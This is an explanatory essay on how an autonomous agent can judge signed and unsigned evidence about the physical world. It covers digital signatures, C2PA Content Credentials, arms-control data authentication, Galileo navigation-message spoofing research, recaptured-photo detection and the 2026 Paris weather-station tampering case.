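# How Autonomous Agents Should Weigh Signed and Unsigned Evidence About the World

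## What signed evidence is and why an agent might prefer it

An autonomous agent is a software system that takes in information, decides what to do and acts without waiting for a person to approve each step. It learns nearly everything it knows about the physical world from messages, such as camera frames, meter readings, satellite positions, documents and the output of other programs. Signed evidence is a report with a digital signature that lets the agent check where the report came from and whether it has been altered. Unsigned evidence is a report without a signature the agent can check, even if the report is accurate.

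Most evidence is unsigned, and anyone who can get a message to the agent can easily add more. Signed evidence is harder to forge because the forger needs a secret key that ideally never leaves the device it belongs to, so an agent has reason to prefer it. How strong that preference should be is less clear, because a signature protects only part of the path from an event in the world to a message in the agent's memory.

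### The path from a gate to an agent

Suppose a camera watches the north gate of a freight yard, and an agent sends trucks through that gate. At 14:02 the agent receives the message "gate open". Light from the gate had passed through the camera's lens to an image sensor, which turned it into numbers, and software in the camera had classified those numbers as an open gate. A signing component had then signed the message, and the network had carried it through several machines that the agent does not control. The agent checks the signature. Errors and fraud can enter at any point on this path, but the signature protects the message only between the signer and the agent. If the classifier mistook a closed gate for an open one, the signature would still be valid.

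Signing begins with a hash, a function that reduces a file of any size to a short string of fixed length. With a good hash function, changing a single character of the file gives a different string, and nobody has a practical way of finding two files that share one. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from the hash with a private key. Anyone who holds the matching public key can check the value, but cannot produce it. For a message m, a hash function H, a private key sk and a public key pk, the camera computes

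s = Sign(sk, H(m))

and the agent runs Verify(pk, H(m), s), which returns valid or invalid. If someone on the network changes "open" to "closed", H(m) changes and the check fails.

A public key doesn't identify its holder, so a certificate authority signs a statement, called a certificate, that the key belongs to, for example, a particular maker's camera. The authority's own key may depend on a higher authority, and so on up to a root of trust, the key, chip or maker on which every later check depends. A trust list records which signers or authorities the agent accepts. Web browsers have used this system for decades. It is also used by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body behind Content Credentials, an open standard for attaching signed statements about origin and edits to images, audio and video. C2PA (2025) explains that the coalition uses the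 same type of certificate as browsers but keeps its own trust list. The coalition also recommends storing a time-stamp and the certificate's revocation status with the file, so that a later reader can tell whether the certificate was valid when the file was signed.

To keep the private key safe, a secure chip stores it and signs with it internally, so the rest of the camera can request a signature but cannot read the key. Some designs erase the key when they detect tampering. A trusted execution environment is a region of a general-purpose processor meant to give code and keys similar protection, even from the machine's owner.

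A device with such hardware can also sign statements about itself, which is called attestation. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes specifications for security chips, describes a device with a built-in key pair and a certificate from its vendor. The device signs claims about what it "believes to be true" and sends them to a verifier, which compares them with a policy. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet standard for the procedure, separates the roles. An attester (here the camera) produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party (here the agent) uses the result. The agent might learn this way that the 14:02 message came from a genuine camera of a known model, running a known version of its software. That is useful only if somebody has examined the software. Trusted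 Computing Group makes the same point about cloud machines, where a hash of the running program means little to a customer until the program has been audited or publicly released.

### Origin, integrity and truth

The agent needs to establish separately who made the message, whether anyone altered it, and whether the gate is in fact open. Gustavus Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988), named only the first two as the aims of authentication. He defined integrity broadly, so that a message fails the test if someone has altered, repeated or delayed it. This matters at the gate because a message that the camera signed on Monday still carries a valid signature when an attacker sends it again on Tuesday. For his own application, Simmons described including a station number, the date, the time and a message number in the protected data, and the gate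 camera can do the same.

He also showed what protection against forgery costs, with an example small enough to fit a gate that is either open or closed. (His own version used instructions to buy or sell a stock.) If the camera sends a bare "open" or "closed", a forger who can reach the channel always succeeds, since the agent accepts either word. Now let the camera and the agent flip two coins in secret beforehand. One coin fixes whether the tag Hi or Lo must accompany "open", and the other fixes the tag for "closed". A forger who knows the scheme but not the coins has one chance in two of sending something acceptable. Seeing a genuine "open, Hi" does not help, because it reveals nothing about the tag for "closed". In general, if the parties choose among |E| secret rules, a forger's best chance of success, P, obeys

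P ≥ 1/√|E|

With four rules, the lower bound on a forger's chance of success is one half. With the 2<sup>56</sup> keys of the Data Encryption Standard, then the American cipher, it is about four in a billion. Simmons noted that a practical system built on that cipher did better than the bound by eight or nine orders of magnitude, because a forger would have to break the cipher to exploit what he had observed. Digital signatures rely on the same kind of infeasible computation. The chance of a lucky guess therefore gives the agent practically no reason to doubt a signed report. The remaining doubts are about stolen keys, faulty devices and misleading scenes in front of the lens.

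According to C2PA, a Content Credential lets a reader confirm that provenance information is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known trust list, but involves no judgment on whether the information is "true". Even statements about origin, such as "taken at the north gate at 14:02", remain the signer's assertions, so the disclaimer applies all the more to what the picture seems to show. IPTC's *C2PA FAQs*, written for news publishers, adds that the checking software can detect a change but cannot determine whether it was malicious or innocent.

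### Two hostile states and one seismic station

Arms control forced engineers early on to separate authentication from secrecy. In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory where Simmons worked, had to authenticate data from seismic stations that would verify Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The usual military method was to encrypt an order together with a code from a sealed packet, which kept outsiders from reading it. But the Soviet Union, as host, had to be able to read everything the stations sent, to make sure the United States was not transmitting more than the treaty allowed. The United States had to be sure that the Soviet Union could not replace the record of an explosion with a record of quiet ground. Simmons thought this was apparently the first application to require authentication without secrecy.

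The compromise that he, Stewart and Stokes found in 1972 left the seismic data readable and appended a short authenticator, or tag, which cryptographers now call a message authentication code. The station computed the tag from the whole message and encrypted it with a secret key. The host could read the data at once, but could confirm that the tag concealed nothing only after the monitor handed over the key. Both sides relied on the difficulty of finding a key. The host would have had to work out the key from the messages he saw to forge data, while a monitor who wanted to hide a message in the tag would have had to find a key that made it look like an honest tag.

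Public-key cryptography, which reached the open literature several years later, removed the wait. The United States could put a private key in the borehole with the seismometers, have it destroyed if anyone tampered with the package, and give the public key to the host. But the Americans knew the private key, so the Soviets could dismiss an incriminating record as an American fabrication. This would matter a great deal if the United States took its case to the United Nations, but not if it only meant to convince itself and then withdraw from the treaty. The same distinction applies to the freight yard, where an agent may need to decide whether to send a truck, and its owner may later need to show an insurer why the truck went.

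Simmons and his colleagues first considered combining contributions from all the parties into one key, but gave up the idea because of practical difficulties over trust in the equipment. They chose instead to pass the data through a chain of signing units, one each from the host, the monitor and the arbiter. Each party would build its own unit and use a key that only it knew. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) concluded that each participant now needed to trust only the part he had contributed, and that the participants could produce an undetectable forgery only if they all colluded. After nearly two decades of work, he considered the technical solution complete.

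Sandia National Laboratories also built such equipment. Its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes an instrument package that authenticated its data in one-second blocks. The authenticator sat near the seismometers at the bottom of the borehole, behind a radiation shield that prevented probing for the keys, and it destroyed the keys if anyone tried to raise the assembly. This placement matters because someone can substitute data anywhere along the cable between a sensor and its signer, before a signature protects the data. A gate camera that signs footage inside its own housing therefore gives an agent stronger evidence than one that sends its footage to a server in the yard office to be signed an hour later.

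When negotiators drew up the comprehensive test ban in the 1990s, a Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. Craft pointed out in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* that this required an infrastructure for generating and distributing keys. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified the receiving data centre as a potential single point of failure.

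### The assumption that the sensor is sound

Simmons openly assumed that the data acquisition system worked, and his solution addressed only the forgery, modification or retransmission of its data. Arms-control researchers no longer make that assumption. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses "authentication" to mean establishing that the measuring equipment itself works as intended, and describes this as an open problem.

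They consider an inspection of nuclear warheads with a radiation detector that the inspected state has previously held. In one attack they built, hidden code replaces functions in a common numerical library, so that the system counts a random tenth of the gamma rays twice during the inspection. The state could then remove a tenth of the gamma-emitting material from a weapon and still pass. The measurement program itself is unchanged, so a hash of its source code still matches. A signing chip placed after that library would have put a valid signature on the inflated counts.

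Vavrek and colleagues propose to defend against tampering by testing how the whole apparatus behaves. Before handing the detector over, the inspector runs it through a secret random sequence of settings and records the output. Afterwards the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for differences too large to be explained by the random noise of radioactive decay. In the laboratory the method detected both kinds of tampering they tried. However, an agent reading a stranger's camera over a network lacks the physical access and trusted baseline that the method requires.

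In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to close this gap with mathematics. They argue that an adversary can manufacture evidence, that only proof is absolutely trustworthy, and that society should therefore build its critical machines so that software can check proofs of their safety. One of their challenge problems is to build sensors that give extremely high confidence in the state of a physical system, with cryptographic signatures and checkable proofs behind each report. But a proof applies to a formal model of the device. Even if it established that the camera's software handles every possible image according to its specification, someone could still fool the camera by holding a photograph of an open gate in front of the lens. Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim otherwise. They note that an attacker might hack a single video camera, propose using several sensors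 whose reports a system can check for consistency, and call for a framework, which does not yet exist, for quantifying how reliable sensor information is.

Tegmark and Omohundro agree with the provenance engineers on what the cryptography does. C2PA records who asserted what and grades how securely the signing product was built, but leaves fact-checkers and forensic tools to judge whether the assertions are true. Tegmark and Omohundro, however, hope that better hardware, proofs and redundancy will replace much of that judgment.

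### Priority, extra weight or no special standing

In the meantime, an agent needs a rule for weighing signed against unsigned evidence. Suppose the camera sends a signed message that the gate is open, but the gatekeeper sends an unsigned text saying he closed it at 13:50, and unsigned position data show a truck standing still outside.

Under strict priority, the agent believes the signed report over any unsigned reports that contradict it, so it sends the next truck. The rule is easy to audit, and an attacker gains nothing by flooding the agent with unsigned messages. But anyone who steals the camera's key or stages a false scene in front of it can control what the agent believes about the gate, regardless of the agent's other evidence.

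If an agent gives signed reports extra weight, the camera's report counts for more when it is signed, but enough good unsigned evidence can still outweigh it. The natural measure of this weight is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message "open" is if the gate is open than if it is closed. A signature raises the ratio by making it unlikely that a stranger on the network wrote the message, but it doesn't prevent the camera from misreading shadows. This rule is difficult to apply because somebody has to supply the probabilities.

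The remaining option is to give signatures no special standing and judge each source by its record and by how well its report fits the other evidence. The engineers' disclaimer supports this option. If a signature is no evidence of truth, a gatekeeper who has been right for ten years deserves more belief than a new camera. But even an agent that cares only about reliability has to check where a report came from before it can use the source's record, because on an open network anyone can send a text that claims to come from the gatekeeper.

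In the test-ban network, the data centre does not use data with a failed signature to detect events, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). Analysts still check the data that pass, watching each station's background for sudden changes and comparing its signals with those from the rest of the network. A valid signature is therefore required, but much of the remaining assurance comes from agreement with other stations. The rule suits a system whose stations all sign. If the agent at the freight yard refused everything unsigned, it would be left with one camera and nothing to compare it with.

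## Working out what a signature vouches for

An agent can start evaluating any signed report by writing down the claim the signer signed and the claim the agent needs to establish before it can act. It then lists what else must be true for the first to support the second.

For the gate camera, the signed proposition is "a device holding a key certified for this camera signed the text 'north gate open, 14:02'". The agent needs to know whether a truck arriving at 14:10 can drive through. To conclude that it can, the agent has to assume that the camera still points at the north gate, its clock is right, its software read the picture correctly, nobody put a false scene in front of the lens, and nobody has shut the gate since. The signature supports none of these assumptions. The agent can test some of them, for example by comparing the camera's clock with its own, and has to treat the rest as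 risks. It helps to word the signed proposition narrowly, because "the camera saw an open gate" already assumes that the scene was real and the software read it correctly.

Signers rarely list what their signatures do and don't vouch for, but Guan (2026), in *AEX*, does so for a kind of signer that many agents will deal with, companies that sell language model answers over the internet. Guan was responding to an audit by Zhang and colleagues, who found 17 unofficial services that claimed to be compatible with official model interfaces. In that audit, 45.83% of the endpoints evaluated failed tests of model identity. In Guan's design, the provider signs a statement that ties a particular request to a particular response. The signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that a specific model produced it. An agent that needs to know which model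 answered would therefore still need other evidence after verifying the signature.

### Six checks, in order

Before working on the list, the agent must establish that the signed proposition holds. The order of the checks matters. For example, a matching hash doesn't show that a file is authentic unless the signature is valid, because a forger can alter the file and compute a new hash.

1. The agent computes the hash of the content it received and compares it with the hash in the signed statement. A mismatch means that the signer signed some other content. Routine compression can cause this as easily as fraud, so the agent should treat the content as unsigned, which is different from treating it as false.

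2. It verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. If this fails, someone changed the statement after signing or used a different key, and the agent cannot attribute any of it to the named signer. C2PA publishes test files with separate error codes for a hash mismatch, an invalid signature and an altered assertion, and an agent should keep the same distinction in its log.

3. It traces the certificate to an authority on its trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if it is intact and "trusted" only if the signer is also on the C2PA Trust List. Anyone can generate a key and issue a certificate in any name, so a credential that is valid but not trusted shows only that the content has not changed since some unidentified party signed it. The freight yard can put its own cameras on a private list.

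4. It asks whether the authority has revoked the certificate, as Nikon's certificates were in 2025 after a flaw in one of its cameras. The agent should reject signatures made after the revocation. Earlier ones may still count if they carry a trusted time-stamp, as C2PA's *Content Credentials* provides for, since a thief with a stolen key can write any other date. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes a separate list of the authorities that issue these time-stamps.

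5. It checks freshness by comparing the time and message number in the signed data with its own clock and log. If it can question the source, it can send a nonce (a random number used once) and look for it in the signed reply, as Guan's design allows. A failure means that the report is late or that someone has replayed it. It may have been true when the source signed it.

6. It reads the assurance level, the grade for how well the signing product protects its keys and its signing process. A low level leaves the other results standing. It means that an outsider could more easily have made the product sign something it should not have, so the agent should give the report less weight or look for another source.

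An agent should record the result of a check it could not run as unknown, rather than as a pass or a failure. If it treated an unanswered revocation query as a pass, an attacker could bypass the check by blocking the connection to the revocation server. Guan guards against a similar attack by letting the client require a signature, in which case a service that cannot supply one must return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

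### Satellite navigation: signed data, unsigned distances

With Galileo, the European Union's counterpart to GPS, every check can pass even when the claim an agent needs is false. Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, became operational in July 2025. EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, explains in *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* that it lets a receiver verify that navigation data come from Galileo and are unmodified.

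The authenticated proposition is therefore "Galileo issued these orbit and clock data for this half-minute". The agent at the freight yard needs "truck 12 is outside the north gate now". To get from one to the other, the truck's receiver solves an equation of this form for each of at least four satellites:

√((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·t = ρᵢ

Here (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, t its clock error, c the speed of light and (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) the position of satellite i. The last term, ρᵢ, is the pseudorange, an apparent distance that the receiver derives from the signal's arrival time. Galileo authenticates the data that give the satellite's position, but no signature covers the pseudorange, which the receiver measures itself.

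Galileo has only 40 bits for authentication in each two-second page of its message, and it mostly uses short tags instead of full digital signatures. Computing a tag takes a secret key, and if every receiver held that key, the owner of any receiver could forge messages. Galileo therefore publishes each key only after using it. The satellite sends the navigation data in one 30-second block, the tags in the next and the key in the one after that, so a receiver can authenticate the data about a minute after they arrive. The seismic stations that Simmons and his colleagues designed in 1972 made the host wait for a key in much the same way.

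A receiver also has to know that a published key is genuine. Galileo prepares a long chain of keys in advance, starting from a random secret and computing each key from the one before:

Kₙ = Hash(Kₙ₊₁)

The chain ends at a root key, K₀, which Galileo signs with an ordinary digital signature. Galileo then uses the keys in reverse order. A receiver that gets K₅ can hash it and confirm that the result is K₄, but it cannot work out K₆.

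Once Galileo releases a key, anyone can use it to make valid tags for false data. The receiver must therefore check that the data and tags arrived before then, which requires a clock that does not depend on the signal. The receiver compares the time in the signal with that clock and does not authenticate the data if the two differ by more than a set limit, usually less than 30 seconds.

None of this stops an attacker from recording genuine signals and broadcasting them again. The data, tags and keys are unchanged, so they verify. If the recording antenna is at a depot 40 kilometres away, the truck's receiver will calculate the depot's position. The relay delays every signal equally, which adds the same amount to every pseudorange. This changes the calculated clock error t but not the calculated position. The time check is much too coarse to detect the delay, because it tolerates differences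 of seconds and light travels 300 metres in a microsecond.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*, tried this on a commercial receiver made by Septentrio. They recorded live signals with one radio and rebroadcast them with another after a computer added a delay. Just after starting up, the receiver accepted signals delayed by 29.5 seconds and rejected those delayed by 30.5. It rejected signals replayed 32 seconds late until the researchers also tampered with the internet time service it used to set its clock. The receiver then measured a difference of only 0.771 seconds between its clock and the signals' time, and accepted the signals as authentic.

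A receiver that was already tracking the satellites was harder to fool. Wang and colleagues first jammed it until it lost the genuine signals, then began the replay. The takeover worked at delays of up to 1.4 seconds but failed at 1.5, when the replayed pages no longer lined up with the 30-second blocks the receiver expected. The replayed signals had been recorded close to the receiver, so the experiment shows that an attacker can control which signals the receiver tracks, but not that the attacker can shift its reported position by a large distance.

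They also forged navigation data, using old keys to compute valid tags, and made a receiver compute a position in the Indian Ocean off Somalia. They used a software receiver for this because the Septentrio model could not track their simulated signals, and the software receiver's authentication software had no working time check. Since the time check is the defence against old keys, this experiment is weaker evidence about commercial receivers than the replays are.

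Wang and colleagues suggest a shorter time limit, which would make receivers reject more genuine signals whenever network congestion made their clocks less accurate. A shorter limit and a secure clock would stop old recordings and forgeries made with old keys, but a relay that takes a few milliseconds would still get through. EUSPA says only that OSNMA makes replay more difficult, and it plans to add a Signal Authentication Service to protect the pseudoranges.

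The agent receives only a message from the truck, giving a position that the truck's receiver has calculated from Galileo's signals. Galileo's authentication ends inside that receiver, so the agent has signed evidence of the position only if the truck's own equipment signs the message. Even then, the agent is also assuming that the equipment is sound. The receiver's log is worth requesting along with the position, because it could show a loss of signal followed by a new position. That pattern should make the agent suspicious, since the takeover that Wang and colleagues carried out began with jamming.

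### What "high confidence" means for a photograph

Suppose the gatekeeper sends a photograph of the gate with a Content Credential attached. The signed proposition is that a certificate holder attached certain statements to exactly this file, but the agent needs to know whether a camera took the picture at the north gate at the stated time.

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a validator can conclude from different results of checking such a file. The researchers assume that a company generates and signs media in a secure data centre and protects each file in three ways. The company attaches a Content Credential. It adds an invisible watermark to the picture, with an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the credential. It also stores a fingerprint, a short value computed from the picture's appearance that survives minor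 edits. The researchers allow three possible results for the attached credential and five each for the watermark and the fingerprint, including one for when the validator cannot access what it needs.

Taking account of known attacks and errors, they listed 60 combinations of credential, watermark and fingerprint results and rated 20 as high confidence. In 16 of these, the attached credential is valid and its hash matches the file. The rating then stays high even if the watermark is undetectable and the fingerprint does not match. In the other four, the attached credential is missing or does not match the file, but the watermark leads to a stored credential that does. An attacker who replaces a credential can produce this pattern. Of the remaining 40 combinations, 28 give low or very low confidence, and 12 do not allow any statement about provenance.

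The combinations are not equally common, so a third of them does not correspond to a third of files. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no usable result until Content Credentials are more common, because those files were never signed.

In the study, "high confidence" means that the file is the one the signer signed and that the statements attached to it are the signer's own, unchanged. It does not by itself mean that the statements are accurate. Young and colleagues accept them as accurate when Microsoft both generated and signed the file online, because they think the administrators of such a service have good reason to run it properly and can be trusted to do so. They may well be right, but Microsoft is vouching for its own service, so an outside agent should list their claim as an assumption. Accurate statements can also mislead, for example when a trivial edit with an AI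 tool puts an AI label on a real photograph.

The study is far more doubtful about cameras, arguing that a conventional device that signs offline cannot give high-confidence results and that makers need to build secure enclaves into the hardware. The owner of a personal computer can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the credential. Secure hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Phones are more secure because they protect apps from one another and from the owner, and can attest that the expected program is running. The gatekeeper's photograph could therefore pass the same checks as a file from Microsoft's data centre and still deserve less trust.

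### Assurance levels and the devices that hold them

C2PA shows this difference through assurance levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines a level as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. Level 2 is the higher of the two levels. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product according to its security design, including how it generates and stores keys and how it resists abuse. An individual device may hold a lower level than its product's maximum, so the agent should read the level from the certificate it received, which records it in a machine-readable field, and not infer it from the model name. According to C2PA, the authority may require hardware-backed attestation from the device before issuing the certificate.

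It is less clear how closely anyone examines the products. Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), an account of the programme shortly before its launch, explains that makers would at first assert their own compliance with the requirements, because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to start quickly. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that applicants submit diagrams and documents and answer questions from the programme's staff. Such a review can catch a poor design, but it does not replace an independent attempt to break the finished product.

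The programme is also still small. According to C2PA's deployment guidance, 54 products from 31 companies passed between its launch in June 2025 and 14 May 2026, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Other products can attach Content Credentials without going through the programme, so an agent will encounter credentials with no level.

Google's Pixel Camera app holds Level 2. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced the rating alongside the Pixel 10 in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, and wrote that mobile apps could reach Level 2 only on Android at the time. For any other device, the agent can look up the product in C2PA's public list and compare the entry with the certificate.

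Even the highest level leaves a lot of room for forgery. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that C2PA's verification tool accepted as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He had taken control of a phone's operating system without its attestation detecting this, then used its security chip to sign the image without the key ever leaving the chip. This is the weakness that Young and colleagues describe, in a product with the top rating. An agent that relies on such a phone can conclude from the signature only that someone in control of a phone with this certificate had its chip sign the file. Level 2 makes it less likely that this person was a forger. How much less likely depends on how easily people can take over such phones, which can change within weeks when someone publishes a new exploit.

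Signing closer to the lens reduces the number of assumptions an agent has to make. Apple (2026) has introduced a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, called Reference Image, in which the sensor itself signs the pixel data. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that Apple's cloud servers then develop the picture and Apple signs the result. The agent therefore has two signed claims to consider, one about what the sensor recorded and one about what Apple's servers did with it. The sensor would sign a photograph of a screen like any other photograph. Before the release, Buchanan suspected that Apple's control over both hardware and software would push attackers towards this method, and developers raised the same problem after Apple published the design.

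## Checking whether the scene was staged

A forger who photographs a screen with a genuine camera is using the analog hole, the gap between the world and the sensor, to get a false scene into a protected system. The term comes from the copy-protection disputes of the early 2000s. Film studios could encrypt a film on its way to the television, but the television still had to turn it into pictures and sound that anyone could record, so pirates could copy the film despite the encryption.

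No signature made after the sensor can close this gap. Let w be the scene in front of the gate camera and f(w) the numbers that the sensor produces from it. The camera computes

s = Sign(sk, H(f(w)))

Suppose the gate is closed and someone holds a photograph of the open gate in front of the lens. If f gives the same numbers for the photograph as for an open gate, the camera signs the same message either way, and checking the signature cannot distinguish the two cases. In practice the numbers differ a little because screens and prints leave faint traces, but the agent has to look for them in the picture itself. Signing at the sensor, as Apple's Reference Image mode does, doesn't change f. Other instruments have the same weakness. A thermometer responds to whatever air touches it, and a satellite receiver responds to whatever signals reach its antenna, including rebroadcast ones.

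The agent can make staging harder by measuring more. If the camera also records the distance to everything in view, a forger has to build a scene with the right distances as well as the right colours.

### Recaptured photographs

A recapture is a photograph or film of a screen, projection or print. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, call a recapture misleading when the viewer cannot see that the scene came from a display, usually because the display's edges are outside the frame. In one example, they digitally removed a wallet from a photograph, showed the result on a television and photographed the television with a phone. A forger can also recapture only part of a scene, for instance by photographing a real person in front of a screen that shows a famous place.

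To find out whether people notice, the researchers recruited 43 students at their own institution, with an average age of 24. They explained what a recapture was and then showed each student 16 photographs on a laptop, eight of them originals and eight taken from large, high-quality televisions. The students classified 50.15% correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.88% to 54.42%, so they did no better than someone guessing. They recognised 44% of the recaptures and wrongly suspected about the same share of the originals. (The paper gives their false-positive rate as 56.1%, but that figure fits the overall score only if it is the share of originals they judged correctly.)

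The participants were few and young, and the study did not cover projectors or prints. But the students knew that half the puzzle was to find fakes, and people who don't expect a recapture would presumably do worse. An agent that passes a doubtful photograph to a human reviewer should therefore not count on the reviewer to tell whether it is a recapture.

Scoop, the detection method in the same paper, uses the time-of-flight sensor built into some phones. The sensor emits light and calculates the distance to each point in view from the time the light takes to return. A television two metres away registers as a flat surface at two metres, whatever is on the screen. Walls and floors are flat too, so flatness alone is weak evidence of a screen. Scoop therefore also uses a machine-learning model to estimate depth from the picture.

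Liu and colleagues tried ten such models on photographs of a television. The models registered a flat surface when the television's frame was visible, but when it was not, every model estimated the depth of the scene on the screen, much as a human viewer would. Scoop uses this error as a check. If the picture implies a deep scene but the sensor measures a flat surface, the camera was probably pointing at a display.

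The two depth maps never match exactly, even for a photograph of an unstaged scene, because the sensor's map is coarse and noisy and the model's estimates drift across the picture. Scoop therefore compares them by region instead of by pixel. It divides the measured map into continuous surfaces, takes the same pixels from the estimated map and tests whether they also form a single surface. If they don't, Scoop accepts a near match, such as one surface that covers 90% of the region. If that test fails, it tries to shift and rotate one set of points onto the other. It highlights the region as suspicious only if all three tests fail.

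The test set contained 122 scenes, 78 of them recaptures made with three televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard cut-outs. With an iPhone 14 Pro, Scoop detected 94.81% of the recaptures, a figure the paper also calls its accuracy. The paper reports 0.02% false positives, but this cannot be right, because a single false alarm among the 44 ordinary scenes would be 2.3%. The intended figure was probably 0.02, or about 2%. With a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, Scoop detected 74.03% of recaptures and wrongly flagged 17.78% of ordinary scenes. An agent that received a hundred photographs of ordinary scenes a day would have to investigate about 18 of them if they came from the Samsung phone, or about two if they came from the iPhone.

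Part of the difference comes from resolution. When the researchers reduced the iPhone's depth maps to roughly the Samsung's level of detail, false alarms rose to the same 17.78%, but Scoop still caught 90.91% of the recaptures. The Samsung's extra misses therefore seem to come from the sensor itself. The Samsung's sensor infers distance from a shift in the light's phase, and reflections disturb this method more than the iPhone's, which times the light directly. The researchers also had to calibrate the Samsung's sensor by hand. An agent that relies on depth data would need to know the phone model and how well the check works on it.

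The method is slow at full resolution. Comparing the maps took 69 seconds per iPhone photograph on average, and about three seconds at the lower resolution. The researchers had not optimised the code, and they used a powerful graphics card for the depth estimates. The full-resolution depth map added about 27% to the size of an iPhone photograph, and capturing a depth map on the Samsung phone used 56% more energy than taking an ordinary photograph. With a truck due in eight minutes, the agent at the freight yard can wait 69 seconds for one picture, but it could not check live video frame by frame. Comparing whole frames would be faster, but it would miss partial recaptures.

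### What depth cannot detect

Scoop works only against flat displays, and a life-size, three-dimensional model of the gate would produce matching depth maps. Liu and colleagues did not test such props, which they expect a forger would need to make carefully and at full size. They also had no curved screens to test.

The phones' sensors reach about 8 metres. The researchers consider this enough for most indoor scenes, because a screen large enough to fill the view from further away is expensive. A yard gate may well stand 20 metres from its camera, too far for the sensor to confirm the gate's shape. The sensor could still help, because the camera is fixed and the agent knows that nothing should be within a few metres of the lens. A surface at 60 centimetres is reason enough to distrust the picture.

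Flat subjects are harder to check. A paper delivery note is flat, and so is a screen showing an altered copy of it. If a driver photographs either one, the two depth maps agree and Scoop detects nothing wrong. For documents, the agent does better to ask the issuer for a digitally signed original.

The method also assumes that the forger has not compromised the camera. A forger who controlled the phone's software, as Buchanan did with a Pixel, might be able to supply a fake depth map with the fake picture. Even on an uncompromised phone, the signature must cover the depth map and the photograph together, or the forger can replace one of them. Scoop stores the depth data in the signed provenance information and lets later edits remove depth values but never add them.

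Older detectors look for the faint interference patterns that screens leave in a photograph. They need no extra sensor, but Liu and colleagues point out that developers have to train them on particular display panels. New panels appear constantly, and prints and projections don't produce the same patterns.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

In April 2026 someone appears to have used a weather station to exploit the analog hole for money. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, settled bets on the highest daily temperature in Paris using readings from a single station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Météo-France, the national weather service, runs the station.

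On the evening of 6 April the reading rose suddenly to 22°C after an afternoon of about 18°C. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that one user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. The reading jumped again on 15 April. After reaching 18.8°C in the late afternoon and falling to 16.9°C, it climbed to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to the station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake. Bets on the contracts for the two days totaled about $1.4 million.

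Members of Infoclimat, an association of French weather enthusiasts, alerted Météo-France to both jumps. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who watches the station closely because his company certifies weather insurance for clients there. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data.

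Nobody has confirmed how the readings came about. The most popular theory online is that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer, and Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* describes the sensor as easy to reach from a public road. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a 17 July notice from the French gambling regulator, describes no later step in the investigation and mentions no arrest or charge. The regulator had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on 16 July. By late August Polymarket was contesting the ban, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026).

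None of these accounts describes the readings as signed, and signing would not have helped against a hairdryer. The station would have validly signed "21.9°C", which may well have been the true temperature of the air touching the sensor, even though the bets were about the weather in Paris. A signature made at the sensor could have revealed a change to the number on its way to the website, but the physical findings suggest that the problem began at the sensor.

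Polymarket switched to the station at Paris-Le Bourget airport on 19 April. Mealha (2026) reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that it neither cancelled the contracts nor refunded the bets. Mealha adds that a betting market has no internal way to check the truth when its primary source is corrupt. Changing stations did not solve this problem, because the bets still depended on one thermometer that someone might reach. If Polymarket had used the median of three stations, a cheat would have had to heat at least two of them.

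### Cross-checks and their costs

The easiest check is physical plausibility, which needs only software and some past data. A rise of 5°C in 12 minutes is 25°C an hour, whereas a sunny spring morning warms the air by perhaps a degree or two an hour, and this rise came at a time of day when the air was cooling. At the freight yard, a gate that takes 20 seconds to swing open cannot be closed in one frame and fully open in the next, and shadows in a picture dated 14:02 should match the sun's position at that time.

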